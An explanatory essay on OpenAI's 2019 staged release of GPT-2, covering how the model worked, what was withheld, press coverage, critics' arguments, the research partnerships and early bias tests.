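# What OpenAI's Delayed Release of GPT-2 Achieved

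## GPT-2 and how it was released in 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that can write text because it is trained to predict the next piece of a text. The San Francisco research laboratory OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 could continue a few opening lines for a page or more, in prose that sometimes came close to human writing. OpenAI had built it in four sizes but at first published only the smallest, because it was concerned that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released the other three one at a time, ending with the largest on 5 November 2019, 264 days after the announcement.

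AI researchers were used to sharing their trained models, and the delay soon drew more attention than the model did. In its post on the last release, OpenAI described the series of releases as a "test case" for developers of more powerful models. A delay like this might keep a model from some people who would misuse it. It might also give researchers time to assess the risk, give others time to build defences, or change what laboratories consider normal to publish. How much of this was possible with GPT-2 depends partly on what the model could do and what OpenAI held back.

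### How a language model produces text

Given the unfinished sentence "The train was late, so she missed her", a language model computes a probability for each possible next word. In an invented example, "connection" might get 40%, "flight" 24% and "meeting" 16%, while thousands of other words share the remaining 20%. To produce text, a much simpler program picks one of these words, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again on the longer sentence, for as long as the user likes. GPT-2 works this way, but with fragments of words as well as whole ones.

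The rule for picking the next word is called the sampling method. Always taking the most likely word tends to produce dull, repetitive text. Drawing from the whole list in proportion to the probabilities occasionally produces a strange word, which can disrupt everything after it. For the examples in its announcement, OpenAI used a compromise called top-k sampling, in which the program discards all but the k most likely words and draws from those. With k set to 3, only "connection", "flight" and "meeting" remain, and their probabilities rise to 50%, 30% and 20%. The sampling method also affects how easily software can recognise the text as machine-written.

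The model computes these probabilities through a long calculation on the words so far and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Before training, the parameters are random, and so are the predictions. Training runs the model over real text, where the next word is known, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. If the text had "missed her flight", the shift would raise the probability of "flight" slightly above 24%. The parameters' values after a great many such corrections are the model's weights. They fit in a file of ordinary size, and anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run, copy or alter the model without asking its maker.

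One way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of texts. Fine-tuning the example model on hospital letters would move "appointment" up the list. OpenAI gave the example of a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which could write a review for a given product category and star rating. Fine-tuning takes far less text and computing than the original training, so having the weights saves most of the work for someone with a particular misuse in mind.

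Researchers compare language models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the words of a text, its perplexity on that text is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N), which equals 1 when prediction is perfect. For example, if a text has two words and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words.

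The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* used perplexity to show how much GPT-2 had improved on earlier systems. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long stretch of preceding text, GPT-2 lowered the best system's perplexity from 99 to 8.6. People score roughly 1 to 2.

### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2's design included little that was new. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and OpenAI described it as a direct scale-up of its 2018 model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of reasonable quality without reading them, it used only those linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit with at least 3 "karma", a score based on users' votes.

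The technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), is mainly about how a model trained only to predict text begins to learn other tasks. On CoQA, a set of questions about short documents, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers. It matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using any of the more than 127,000 training examples. It also scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. GPT-2 remained well behind specialised systems in translation, summarisation and question answering.

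The samples of its writing caused more of a stir than any of these scores. For the best-known one, OpenAI supplied two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with a news story in which a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz comes upon the animals' valley. The story reads so smoothly that it is easy to miss the unicorns' four horns. According to Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), the software needed ten attempts to produce the story.

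Another sample, which The Next Web reprinted, is more relevant to the worry about fake news. The prompt described, in two sentences, the fictitious theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news agency report, with an email from the Department of Energy and a quotation from a fictitious "Tom Hicks, the U.S. Energy Secretary".

OpenAI said that it took a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in the training pages, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, the model seemed to produce reasonable text about half the time. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. The typical failures were repetition, sudden changes of topic and mistakes about how the world works, such as fires burning under water.

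The figure of one half is more an impression than a measurement, since OpenAI did not report who judged the samples or how many there were. OpenAI also chose the published examples by hand, though it believed them to be "not too unrepresentative". Even at a success rate of one half, someone who wants a single convincing article can discard the failures, and three independent tries yield at least one usable text seven times out of eight. A low success rate does limit the use of GPT-2 when nobody checks the output.

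### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

Machine-learning researchers in this period could release four things for others to use: a paper describing the method, the code, the data and the trained weights. Papers were universal, and code was becoming so. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports figures for two of the field's main conferences. At NeurIPS in 2018, fewer than half of the accepted papers came with code. At ICML in 2019 the share was 67% by the time of the final versions, and at NeurIPS later that year it was 74.4%. The NeurIPS 2019 organisers expected code with papers on new algorithms but did not require it.

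These figures cover code only. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that AI researchers were "usually extremely open about sharing" trained models, and called OpenAI's decision unusual. Howard had helped create ULMFiT, one of the language models that came shortly before GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* placed GPT-2 in a line with ULMFiT, the Allen Institute's ELMo, Google's BERT and OpenAI's own first GPT. Researchers elsewhere regularly adapted such models to their own tasks.

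In February 2019 OpenAI published the paper, the weights of the smallest model and the sampling code, which turns a trained model's predictions into text. The licence was permissive, with an added request to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output. OpenAI withheld the weights of the three larger models, the dataset and the training code.

Without the weights of the larger models, outsiders could not run the better versions of GPT-2. Without the dataset and the training code, anyone who wanted to build an equivalent had to collect millions of web pages again, write the training program and pay for the computing. The paper still explained the design, and OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some researchers had the technical ability to reproduce its results.

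Withholding training code was not unusual at the time, when at least a quarter of papers at the leading conferences came without code. Withholding the weights of a prominent language model was rarer, and OpenAI's stated reason, safety, was rarer still. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation was previously known to have kept AI work secret on safety grounds.

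### The four releases

The February announcement gave no release schedule. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again within six months, so readers could not know whether it was delaying the release or refusing it permanently. In May, OpenAI updated the same post and introduced the term "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models from smallest to largest with a review between steps.

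| Date (2019) | Parameters | First reported as | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | about a quarter | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | half | Report on the release, model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
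| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 100% | Software for detecting GPT-2's text |

The release months come from the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). VentureBeat covered the August release the day it came out, and The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) did the same for the final release in November. The figures for each model's size as a share of the full model come from MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), with the final model added.

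The sizes in both columns are still in use. OpenAI miscounted the parameters of the three smaller models in its paper and early posts, and later added a note saying so beside the published code. The models themselves did not change, so "GPT-2 117M" and "GPT-2 124M" are the same file. A Lawfare article still used the old figures in October 2019. The largest model is sometimes listed at 1,558 million parameters, the unrounded count.

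In May 2019, OpenAI released sample texts from GPT-2, including about 250,000 for each combination of model size and sampling setting, with and without top-k. Anyone could therefore read and analyse a great deal of the largest model's output six months before OpenAI published that model, though they could not choose the prompts or fine-tune it.

### The phrase "too dangerous to release"

In its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement, though people who remember the episode tend to remember OpenAI describing GPT-2 that way.

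The press introduced the stronger wording within a day. Cockburn's article in the *Independent* on 15 February had a headline that attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the model's creators, although none of the passages it quoted from OpenAI contained those words. WIRED made much the same claim in its headline, *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public*.

The Next Web blamed both OpenAI and the press for this. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, in an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and the headlines conflated the two. OpenAI's representatives later said they had not meant to suggest that GPT-2 was known to be dangerous. They were not certain it was safe, and they were more concerned about text generators as a class.

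Journalists had some basis for reporting that OpenAI considered GPT-2 too dangerous to release, since it had withheld the full model over possible misuse. But that is a stronger claim than saying OpenAI was unsure of the risk and wanted time to assess it. If OpenAI had declared the model too dangerous to release, publishing it in full nine months later would look like an admission of error, and any lack of harm afterwards would suggest that it had been wrong. OpenAI could publish the full model in November without contradicting itself if it had only been unsure, though it would still have to show that it had used the time well.

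The press kept using the phrase "too dangerous" even after it had been corrected. In November, The Next Web used it in a headline about the final release, although it had earlier complained at length about the "too dangerous" coverage.

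## Why OpenAI held the model back, and the first objections

OpenAI had been thinking about publishing less for about a year before it announced GPT-2. In February 2018 it published a report on the malicious use of AI that its staff wrote with academics and non-profit groups. In *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), the post introducing the report, OpenAI warned that AI makes many existing attacks cheaper, creates new ones and makes it harder to tell who is responsible. The report raised but did not settle the question of whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons, as Shevlane recounts in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

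Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a charter, a statement of its principles, in which it predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In August 2018 Jack Clark of OpenAI told Axios that selective openness would definitely set research back, but that the trade-off was worthwhile (*Computer science's public safety question*, 2018).

### The argument of February 2019

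The announcement of GPT-2 applied this thinking to an actual model. Language models were becoming easier to steer, OpenAI wrote, towards coherent text on a chosen subject in large quantities. It named four ways in which people might misuse them:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money)

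People already did all of these things by hand, so the argument depended on cost. OpenAI said that text generators, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. Some political groups already used fake accounts and dedicated teams to harass people online, and cheaper text would presumably help them.

OpenAI wrote that the methods behind text generation were so central to AI that nobody could control research on them without slowing the whole field. It did not propose to restrict that research, but a laboratory could still decide what to do with its own trained models. OpenAI quoted the forecast from its charter and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case of it.

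OpenAI conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, so withholding the model would only limit how many organisations did so at first and give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences. In the meantime, OpenAI wanted governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically and the public to become more sceptical of text online.

Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2018 report and by then a researcher at OpenAI, gave The Verge a further reason for holding the model back, which was that releasing it in full would be "irreversible" (Vincent, 2019). OpenAI could still publish later if the model turned out to be harmless, but it could not get the copies back if it published and the model turned out to be harmful. Clark, OpenAI's policy director, pointed to face-swapping software, which its developers had released openly and people soon used to make pornography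 of others without their consent.

This argument requires only that GPT-2 might be dangerous, or that a later model might be and laboratories should practise before it arrives. The second possibility mattered a good deal inside OpenAI. A senior member whom Shevlane calls Cameron said the laboratory withheld the model partly because of possible misuse and partly as "a symbolic thing", to show that a developer could depart from the default. Cameron thought publication norms had to start changing while the change still looked like a joke, because in five years it would be very important.

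Cameron also described a more competitive motive. In January 2019 Google researchers published a post about a related model, Transformer-XL, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release such a system in the usual way and wanted to shape the discussion first. This is an insider's recollection, but it is easier to believe because it does not flatter OpenAI.

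### What a delay could buy

OpenAI stated at least five separate aims, and a delay could achieve some without the others. In its February post, OpenAI mentioned a smaller initial group of organisations and more time for discussion, called for better countermeasures, and hoped that the decision would serve as a case study. In its May update, it made time to study the model's properties and effects an explicit aim, and added that research on detection, bias and misuse would give it the confidence to publish larger versions.

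| Possible gain | Evidence that the delay achieved it |
|---|---|
| Fewer organisations with the model at first | Months pass before anyone else publishes a model as capable, and some groups that could have done so hold off |
| Time for discussion | Researchers, companies or governments reach decisions about publication that they had not reached before, while the full model is still unavailable |
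| Time to study the risk | Studies between the releases measure the risk, and their results affect what OpenAI releases next |
| Time for defences and public adaptation | Websites and others at risk have working countermeasures before the largest model comes out, or readers have become harder to fool |
| A precedent | Other developers delay or restrict models for safety reasons, and GPT-2 demonstrably influenced them |

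A lack of known misuse after the final release would not alone establish any of these gains. It could mean that the delay worked, that the model was never very useful to people who wanted to misuse it, or that nobody noticed the misuse.

The aims also conflict. Public discussion requires publicity, but other laboratories learn from it that the model is worth copying. Howard observed that the hard part of a technology is often showing that a problem can be solved at all, which OpenAI had just done. Studying the risk requires giving outsiders access, and every outsider with a copy of the weights could leak them.

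The precedent is the easiest gain to claim. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI judged the decision mostly by whether it would help the laboratory with similar problems later, and that it would. By that test the decision had succeeded within weeks, whatever happened to GPT-2. A stricter test would consider whether other developers became more cautious, but their caution alone would not prove that OpenAI had influenced them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, had already adopted a policy of not publishing by default in November 2018, three months before OpenAI's announcement.

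### How little OpenAI had tested

In February, OpenAI published no experiment on any of the four misuses. Its evidence was the model's scores, hand-picked samples and a demonstration of fake Amazon reviews. Another sample, in which GPT-2 wrote that Russia had declared war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally fired a missile, appeared the same day in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). The sample shows that the model could write a fake news story, but not how many readers would believe it, whether it was cheaper than one written by a person, or whether people who run disinformation campaigns lacked writers.

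The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had worked with OpenAI on the 2018 report, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. Delip Rao, a specialist in text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, similarly told Vincent that OpenAI had not spent enough time proving that the model was "actually dangerous".

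Brundage said that OpenAI had consulted outside experts about the risks. Daniela Amodei, who managed its language team, told Synced, in *OpenAI Guards Its ML Model Code & Data to Thwart Malicious Usage* (2019), that respected researchers had responded positively to the plan. In the post, OpenAI thanked eleven people, including several academics, for comments on drafts. But these were opinions about a plan and could not supply the missing measurements.

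OpenAI's staff knew about the gap in research. Cameron told Shevlane that a colleague on the policy team had alarmed him in April 2019 by pointing out that they had nowhere near enough research to make good release decisions. A lack of research is a respectable reason to delay a release, provided that somebody does the research in the meantime.

### Who would be stopped

Howard's post was the most careful of the early replies. He had not yet seen anyone make a good case for releasing the model, so he set out to make one, beginning with an estimate of what a copy would cost.

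OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in machine learning. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would take 80 processors a month. Amazon rented out servers with eight processors for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month. Ten servers would cost roughly $50,000 for the month, which he doubled to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy a machine with eight processors for about $20,000. These were rough guesses, and Howard assumed that improvements in OpenAI's training methods would offset the longer training that a bigger model probably needed.

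Howard concluded from this that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to copy GPT-2, and that this gave everyone some valuable time to prepare. In computer security, a "zero-day" attack exploits a flaw that nobody has had time to fix, and he did not want AI researchers to treat surprises of that kind as normal.

But he also concluded that a price of $100,000 would keep out small organisations but not a foreign government trying to influence an election, which he considered the most likely serious misuser. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify and answer the disinformation, and he thought a large community would do that better than a few well-funded groups. In his view, withholding the model would delay misuse but leave people with fewer defences and less understanding. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI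 should release it.

Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, saw the same imbalance and had no such doubts. She told Vincent that most academics could not get the necessary computing power, but that a determined, well-funded group, including a state that organised propaganda, could get it fairly easily. She accepted that automated spam and misinformation were a real threat, but did not think that limiting access to this particular model would solve the problem.

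In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton doubted that GPT-2 was special enough for the delay to matter. He called it the kind of good work that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might produce in a month or two. When a commenter pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged this and hoped only to gain a little time, Lipton replied that trying to address an objection was not the same as answering it convincingly.

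GPT-2's lead over earlier models depended on the test. One researcher, whom Shevlane quotes, joked on Twitter that the model's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." That improvement, from 18.3 to 17.5, was indeed small, but the improvement on LAMBADA was very large. Neither result is strong evidence of how well the model could deceive people. Sebastian Ruder, who had developed ULMFiT with Howard, made a more useful observation in his newsletter *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, writing that the samples looked extremely coherent "if you're not concentrating", which is how people often read social media.

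The disagreement is partly about which misusers people have in mind. Withholding the weights could do little more than delay a state with $100,000 to spend by some months. It could do more against a spammer or harasser with no money and no training in machine learning, at least until somebody else published an equivalent model. OpenAI did not say in its February post which of these misusers worried it most, so its supporters and critics could both be right about different cases.

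Rao doubted that even the less capable group would gain much from GPT-2. People who produce fake news mostly copy and paste pieces of other stories, he told Vincent, and spam filters use signals such as the sender's internet address and recent activity as well as the writing. This point seems strong for spam and crude fake news, but it is weaker for reviews and impersonation, where the text has to be new and specific to its target. Lipton had trained much simpler networks in 2015 to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers, and he agreed with OpenAI that the general technology posed some risk.

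Brundage responded to the charge of exaggeration by saying that OpenAI had meant to warn about a broad class of increasingly capable systems as well as GPT-2, and "should have been more precise on that distinction". This answers the charge but somewhat weakens the case for withholding GPT-2 itself.

### Zhang's case for openness

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at The Gradient, argued in an open letter there that secrecy was the wrong remedy for technology like GPT-2. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know what it can do. Stalin could deceive people by having his enemies removed from photographs because few realised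 that photographs could be altered. Thirty years after Photoshop appeared, Zhang wrote, society was relatively unharmed because everyone knew about it.

This is a better argument for announcing GPT-2 than for releasing the weights, since OpenAI had already told the world what the model could do. Zhang answered that few people outside the field read research blogs, while projects built on open code reach a wide public, such as a website that shows realistic faces of people who do not exist. But Photoshop is an imperfect comparison for the misuse OpenAI emphasised, because a reader may know that machines can write comments and still be unable to tell which of a thousand comments a machine wrote. A reply in The Gradient also questioned the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

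Zhang thought none of OpenAI's samples were good enough for direct misuse. He had to correct part of his evidence after Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's lead author, told him he had linked to the wrong page of outputs. The unselected samples were much closer to the published stories than his letter had first suggested.

He accepted a short delay between the paper and the code for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, so that the public could absorb the news before anyone misused the technology. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 was such a case, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

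### Publicity and access for researchers

Many researchers suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted attention. François Chollet, the creator of the machine-learning library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. Anandkumar called it "Malicious BS" on Twitter. Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, said that journalists had tried the large model before the announcement but no researcher he knew of had.

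Lipton thought both sides might be partly right. OpenAI's staff often spoke about AI falling into the wrong hands, and the fake articles could well have worried them. But he also thought the lab had a history of winning outsized press coverage for immature work, often by stressing its implications for human safety. Even if the concern was sincere, he considered a publicity campaign the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

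In reply, Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI had described the model's failures to journalists and hoped they would report more failures after trying the model. He said this had happened, "but perhaps not to the same extent we imagined".

Shevlane argues that almost any laboratory in OpenAI's position would have met this suspicion, because warning that a model has a new and dangerous ability means saying that the ability is new, and other researchers hear that as a claim to scientific credit. OpenAI was also moving away from its non-profit structure and raising money in 2019, so onlookers could easily suspect a financial motive.

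The critics were right that OpenAI wanted attention, because it said it wanted a discussion, and Cameron's account of the worry about Google suggests the same. There is less evidence that OpenAI invented its concern, which it had been voicing since early 2018. The more damaging criticism is that the publicity took up some of the discussion time that the delay was supposed to provide. The Next Web observed that AI researchers ended up arguing about exaggerated press coverage when they might have discussed how to detect machine-written text or when to publish a model.

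A more concrete complaint was that researchers who cannot run a model cannot check its developer's results, look for its weaknesses or build on it. In a panel discussion covered by VentureBeat, Anandkumar argued that the decision would most hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources. Zhang conceded that nobody would doubt OpenAI's results, given its reputation, but pointed out that this reputation came from earlier work it had shared. Less honest laboratories could use the same excuse to avoid scrutiny. EFF feared that large companies would follow OpenAI's example and publish less, and asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

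Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the trade-off and was considering inviting more people to test the model. He and his colleague Amanda Askell appeared with Anandkumar and other critics on the same live-streamed panel, TWIML's *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). According to VentureBeat, they said that OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones, and that it had considered a partnership programme for vetted researchers. In February the programme was only a possibility, so it did not yet help anyone who wanted to study the larger models.

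### The comparison with computer security

OpenAI had called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the developers first and publishes the details after they have had time to fix it. EFF rejected the comparison because no company could issue a fix for believable fake news, and because responsible disclosure leads to publication within a reasonable time, while OpenAI had given no date. EFF also argued that no fixed period of secrecy would reduce the danger, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while the public remained ignorant of it.

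The missing date was a weakness, but the wider conclusion goes too far, since people can build detectors or study a model's effects during a delay even if nobody can repair the underlying problem. Advocates of openness often draw on security too, arguing that publishing a weakness helps defenders most. Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), concluded that this benefit is probably smaller in AI. A software company can fix a flaw with an update, but people who learn about fake text still have to decide what to do about it.

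## How the four stages and the research partnerships worked

*GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that OpenAI announced its plan for successive releases only in May 2019. OpenAI wanted the effects of one release to inform the next, whereas in most AI research a laboratory publishes first and the effects on society come later.

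Watching people use a small model reveals little about dangers that come from abilities only the large model has. Little visible misuse of the 124-million-parameter model that spring might only have meant that it wrote too badly to be worth misusing. OpenAI therefore also needed evidence about the models it had not released, which it got from its own tests, published samples of their output and a few outside groups that had access to them.

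### May: seven factors and no thresholds

By May, OpenAI had seen people put the smallest model to good use and had talked to researchers who were building similar ones. In March it had held a dinner on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of technology companies and civil-society groups. According to Shevlane, the guests could not agree on whether company labs should check whether papers could be misused before publishing them.

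OpenAI then released the 355-million-parameter model. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher than for the smallest model but "substantially lower" than for the largest, and it believed that many others could already train something as capable. It gave no figures for either comparison, but it did list some of the factors it had considered:

- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model
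- how much a person had to contribute to producing the text
- how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and when
- signs of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses that OpenAI could not observe
- proofs of concept, such as February's generator of Amazon reviews
- how much demand there was for the models for beneficial purposes
- advice from experts and others with a stake in the decision

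These are sensible things to consider, but OpenAI set no threshold for any of them and did not say how it would weigh them against each other. A larger model is likely to be both easier to misuse and more in demand for good purposes, and the list does not show which should count for more. Outsiders could not use the list to predict OpenAI's next decision or to check afterwards whether it had followed its own criteria.

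It may have been unreasonable to expect numerical thresholds. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths, especially once people fine-tuned them. It was also hard to judge when others would replicate GPT-2, because laboratories kept unpublished work private. But OpenAI could have stated a condition in words, for example that it would stop the release if it found an organised group using GPT-2 to deceive people. Instead it promised to publish its "heuristics for release decisions" at the six-month mark.

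In May, OpenAI published about two million sample texts along with part of the training text, so that researchers could look for differences between human and machine writing. It later added a list of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to the training data. A fixed collection works well for measuring average properties, such as how often a model repeats itself, but researchers can learn much less from it about what a determined person could get the model to write.

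### August: reasons for caution, and a release

On 20 August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model, after spending the summer doing its own research, watching how people used the smaller models and setting up the partnerships. It reported many beneficial uses. Grammarly, which makes writing software, had used GPT-2 to correct grammar, and a tool called Deep TabNine used it to complete programmers' code.

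In its post, OpenAI presented three lessons: coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible, people could find machine-written text convincing, and such text was hard to detect. OpenAI wrote that the evidence about readers made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". The difficulty of detection also seems to be a reason to wait. Yet OpenAI announced these findings together with a model twice the size of the previous one.

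In the accompanying report, OpenAI explained that it had found minimal evidence of misuse, and that the good uses, the partnerships and the discussions about publication norms had given it confidence. It did not explain why these reasons outweighed the reasons for caution, though they may well have been adequate.

OpenAI also did not produce the promised heuristics. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, it wrote that weighing harms and benefits before publication had been difficult, and that there was "an urgent need to develop principled decision-making frameworks". This was candid, but halfway through the procedure, OpenAI was recommending that the field develop the kind of rule OpenAI had expected to have by then.

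OpenAI planned to release the largest model in a few months, and it said for the first time what might stop the release. It considered it "plausible" that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan, but it did not say how serious either would have to be.

### November: the last model

OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model 77 days later. By then, its partners at Cornell University had found that readers considered this model's text only slightly more credible than text from the model already public, which made OpenAI "more inclined" to publish. OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that other organisations had released larger language models since August, and said it had kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a test case of the full process.

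Calling the plan "original" is somewhat misleading, since it dated from May and OpenAI still described it as open to change in August. The wish for a complete test case also differs from the other reasons because it has nothing to do with whether the largest model was safe, and it would have applied equally if the Cornell results had been worse.

When OpenAI updated its report in November, it kept most of the conclusion, changing "774 million" to "1.5 billion" in the sentence about which model it was now confident enough to release. It still expected "similarly beneficial uses with larger models", although the 1.5 billion parameter model was the largest version of GPT-2. It made a more significant change to its claim about misuse, from seeing "minimal potential for misuse" in August to seeing "minimal evidence of planned misuse" in November. The later claim is narrower and easier to defend,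 since OpenAI could look for plans on public forums but had no good way to measure potential.

### What the partners could do

OpenAI announced partnership-based sharing in May and named four partners in August:

| Partner | Subject |
|---|---|
| Cornell University | How susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models |
| Middlebury Institute of International Studies, through its centre on terrorism and extremism | How terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 |
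| University of Oregon | Biases in GPT-2's output |
| University of Texas at Austin | Whether software can still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, and whether a detector for one model works on others |

OpenAI's choice of partners reflects its view of who understood the risks. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a lot with detection, but that nobody in the AI community knew how to think about someone using a model to topple a government in East Africa. OpenAI needed people who studied disinformation to think about that kind of misuse.

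Some partners received a model to run themselves, and others used a secure interface that returned samples on request. Fine-tuning the model is one of the first things a serious misuser would try, but researchers who could only request samples could not do it.

The legal agreement, which OpenAI summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, covered only internal, non-commercial research. Each partner could use the model for the purposes listed in its own appendix and could not pass the model on. Partners had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a report at the end. They also had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds.

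A safety review makes sense for a study that could also serve as instructions for misuse. But OpenAI's summary doesn't mention anyone outside the company deciding what counted as a safety ground, so OpenAI could in principle have blocked unwelcome findings about its own model. There is no sign that it did, and two of the partners' studies, which OpenAI published with its November report, include findings unfavorable to GPT-2.

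Each agreement took extensive negotiation. Liability was probably one sticking point, because it was unlimited for the partner and tightly limited for OpenAI. OpenAI published its agreement as a template but concluded that model sharing could not be standardised. It suggested that a better system might vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms, much as some genetics projects do with their data.

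The negotiations also took up time in a tight schedule. The full studies from Cornell and Middlebury are dated October 2019, so OpenAI had only preliminary results from its partners when it released the 774-million-parameter model in August.

### More partners, more risk of a leak

OpenAI gave security as a reason for keeping the number of partners small, since each additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely. A single leak would be enough to end the delay. If each partner independently had a 2% chance of losing control of the weights (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak among n partners would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 8% for four partners and 64% for fifty.

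Because OpenAI had few partners, almost all AI researchers had to wait for the public releases. Shevlane reports that many resented this because they saw a model's safety as a research question that belonged to them. He argues that OpenAI could enlist far too few outsiders for the research it needed, and that its own policy staff had to do much of the work. One doctoral student he interviewed supported openness because it shows what a model can do, but admitted that by the time open access has shown that people can misuse a model, it is too late to withhold it.

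Applicants did not always get what they needed. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington wanted to study how an adversary might use GPT-2 to write disinformation. He told Shevlane that OpenAI offered his group only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest model, without the weights or any way to change the sampling method. OpenAI's sampling method left a statistical trace that made the text fairly easy to detect, and a capable adversary would use a different method. The group instead built its own model, Grover, which generates and detects fake news.

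Zellers and his colleagues also held back their largest model at first, but Zellers sent the weights to researchers who emailed him. He told Shevlane that he checked who they were by searching for their names online, and that an academic email address helped. This was far quicker than OpenAI's negotiations and gave researchers everything they might need, but an impostor could have got the weights without much trouble. OpenAI's approach kept the weights from most of the people who could have studied them.

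Restricting access also gave researchers a reason to build equivalents of GPT-2. Two graduate students at Brown University originally wanted to study OpenAI's model and later published their own version.

### The bias tests and the model card

In February OpenAI had also listed biased language among its reasons for withholding the larger models. The University of Oregon's task was to develop "bias probes", prompts designed to reveal what a model tends to write about a subject. The tests in OpenAI's report were its own, and it called them preliminary.

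For each test, OpenAI's staff gave GPT-2 the opening of a text, collected at least 100 continuations and sorted them by hand. When the opening concerned a criminal, GPT-2 mostly wrote about a man. When it concerned a victim, GPT-2 wrote about men slightly more often than women. The men had usually been shot, beaten or stabbed, while the women were more often victims of sexual or domestic violence. GPT-2 also tended to describe police suspects as "white" or "black", and it strongly associated the word "God" with Christianity.

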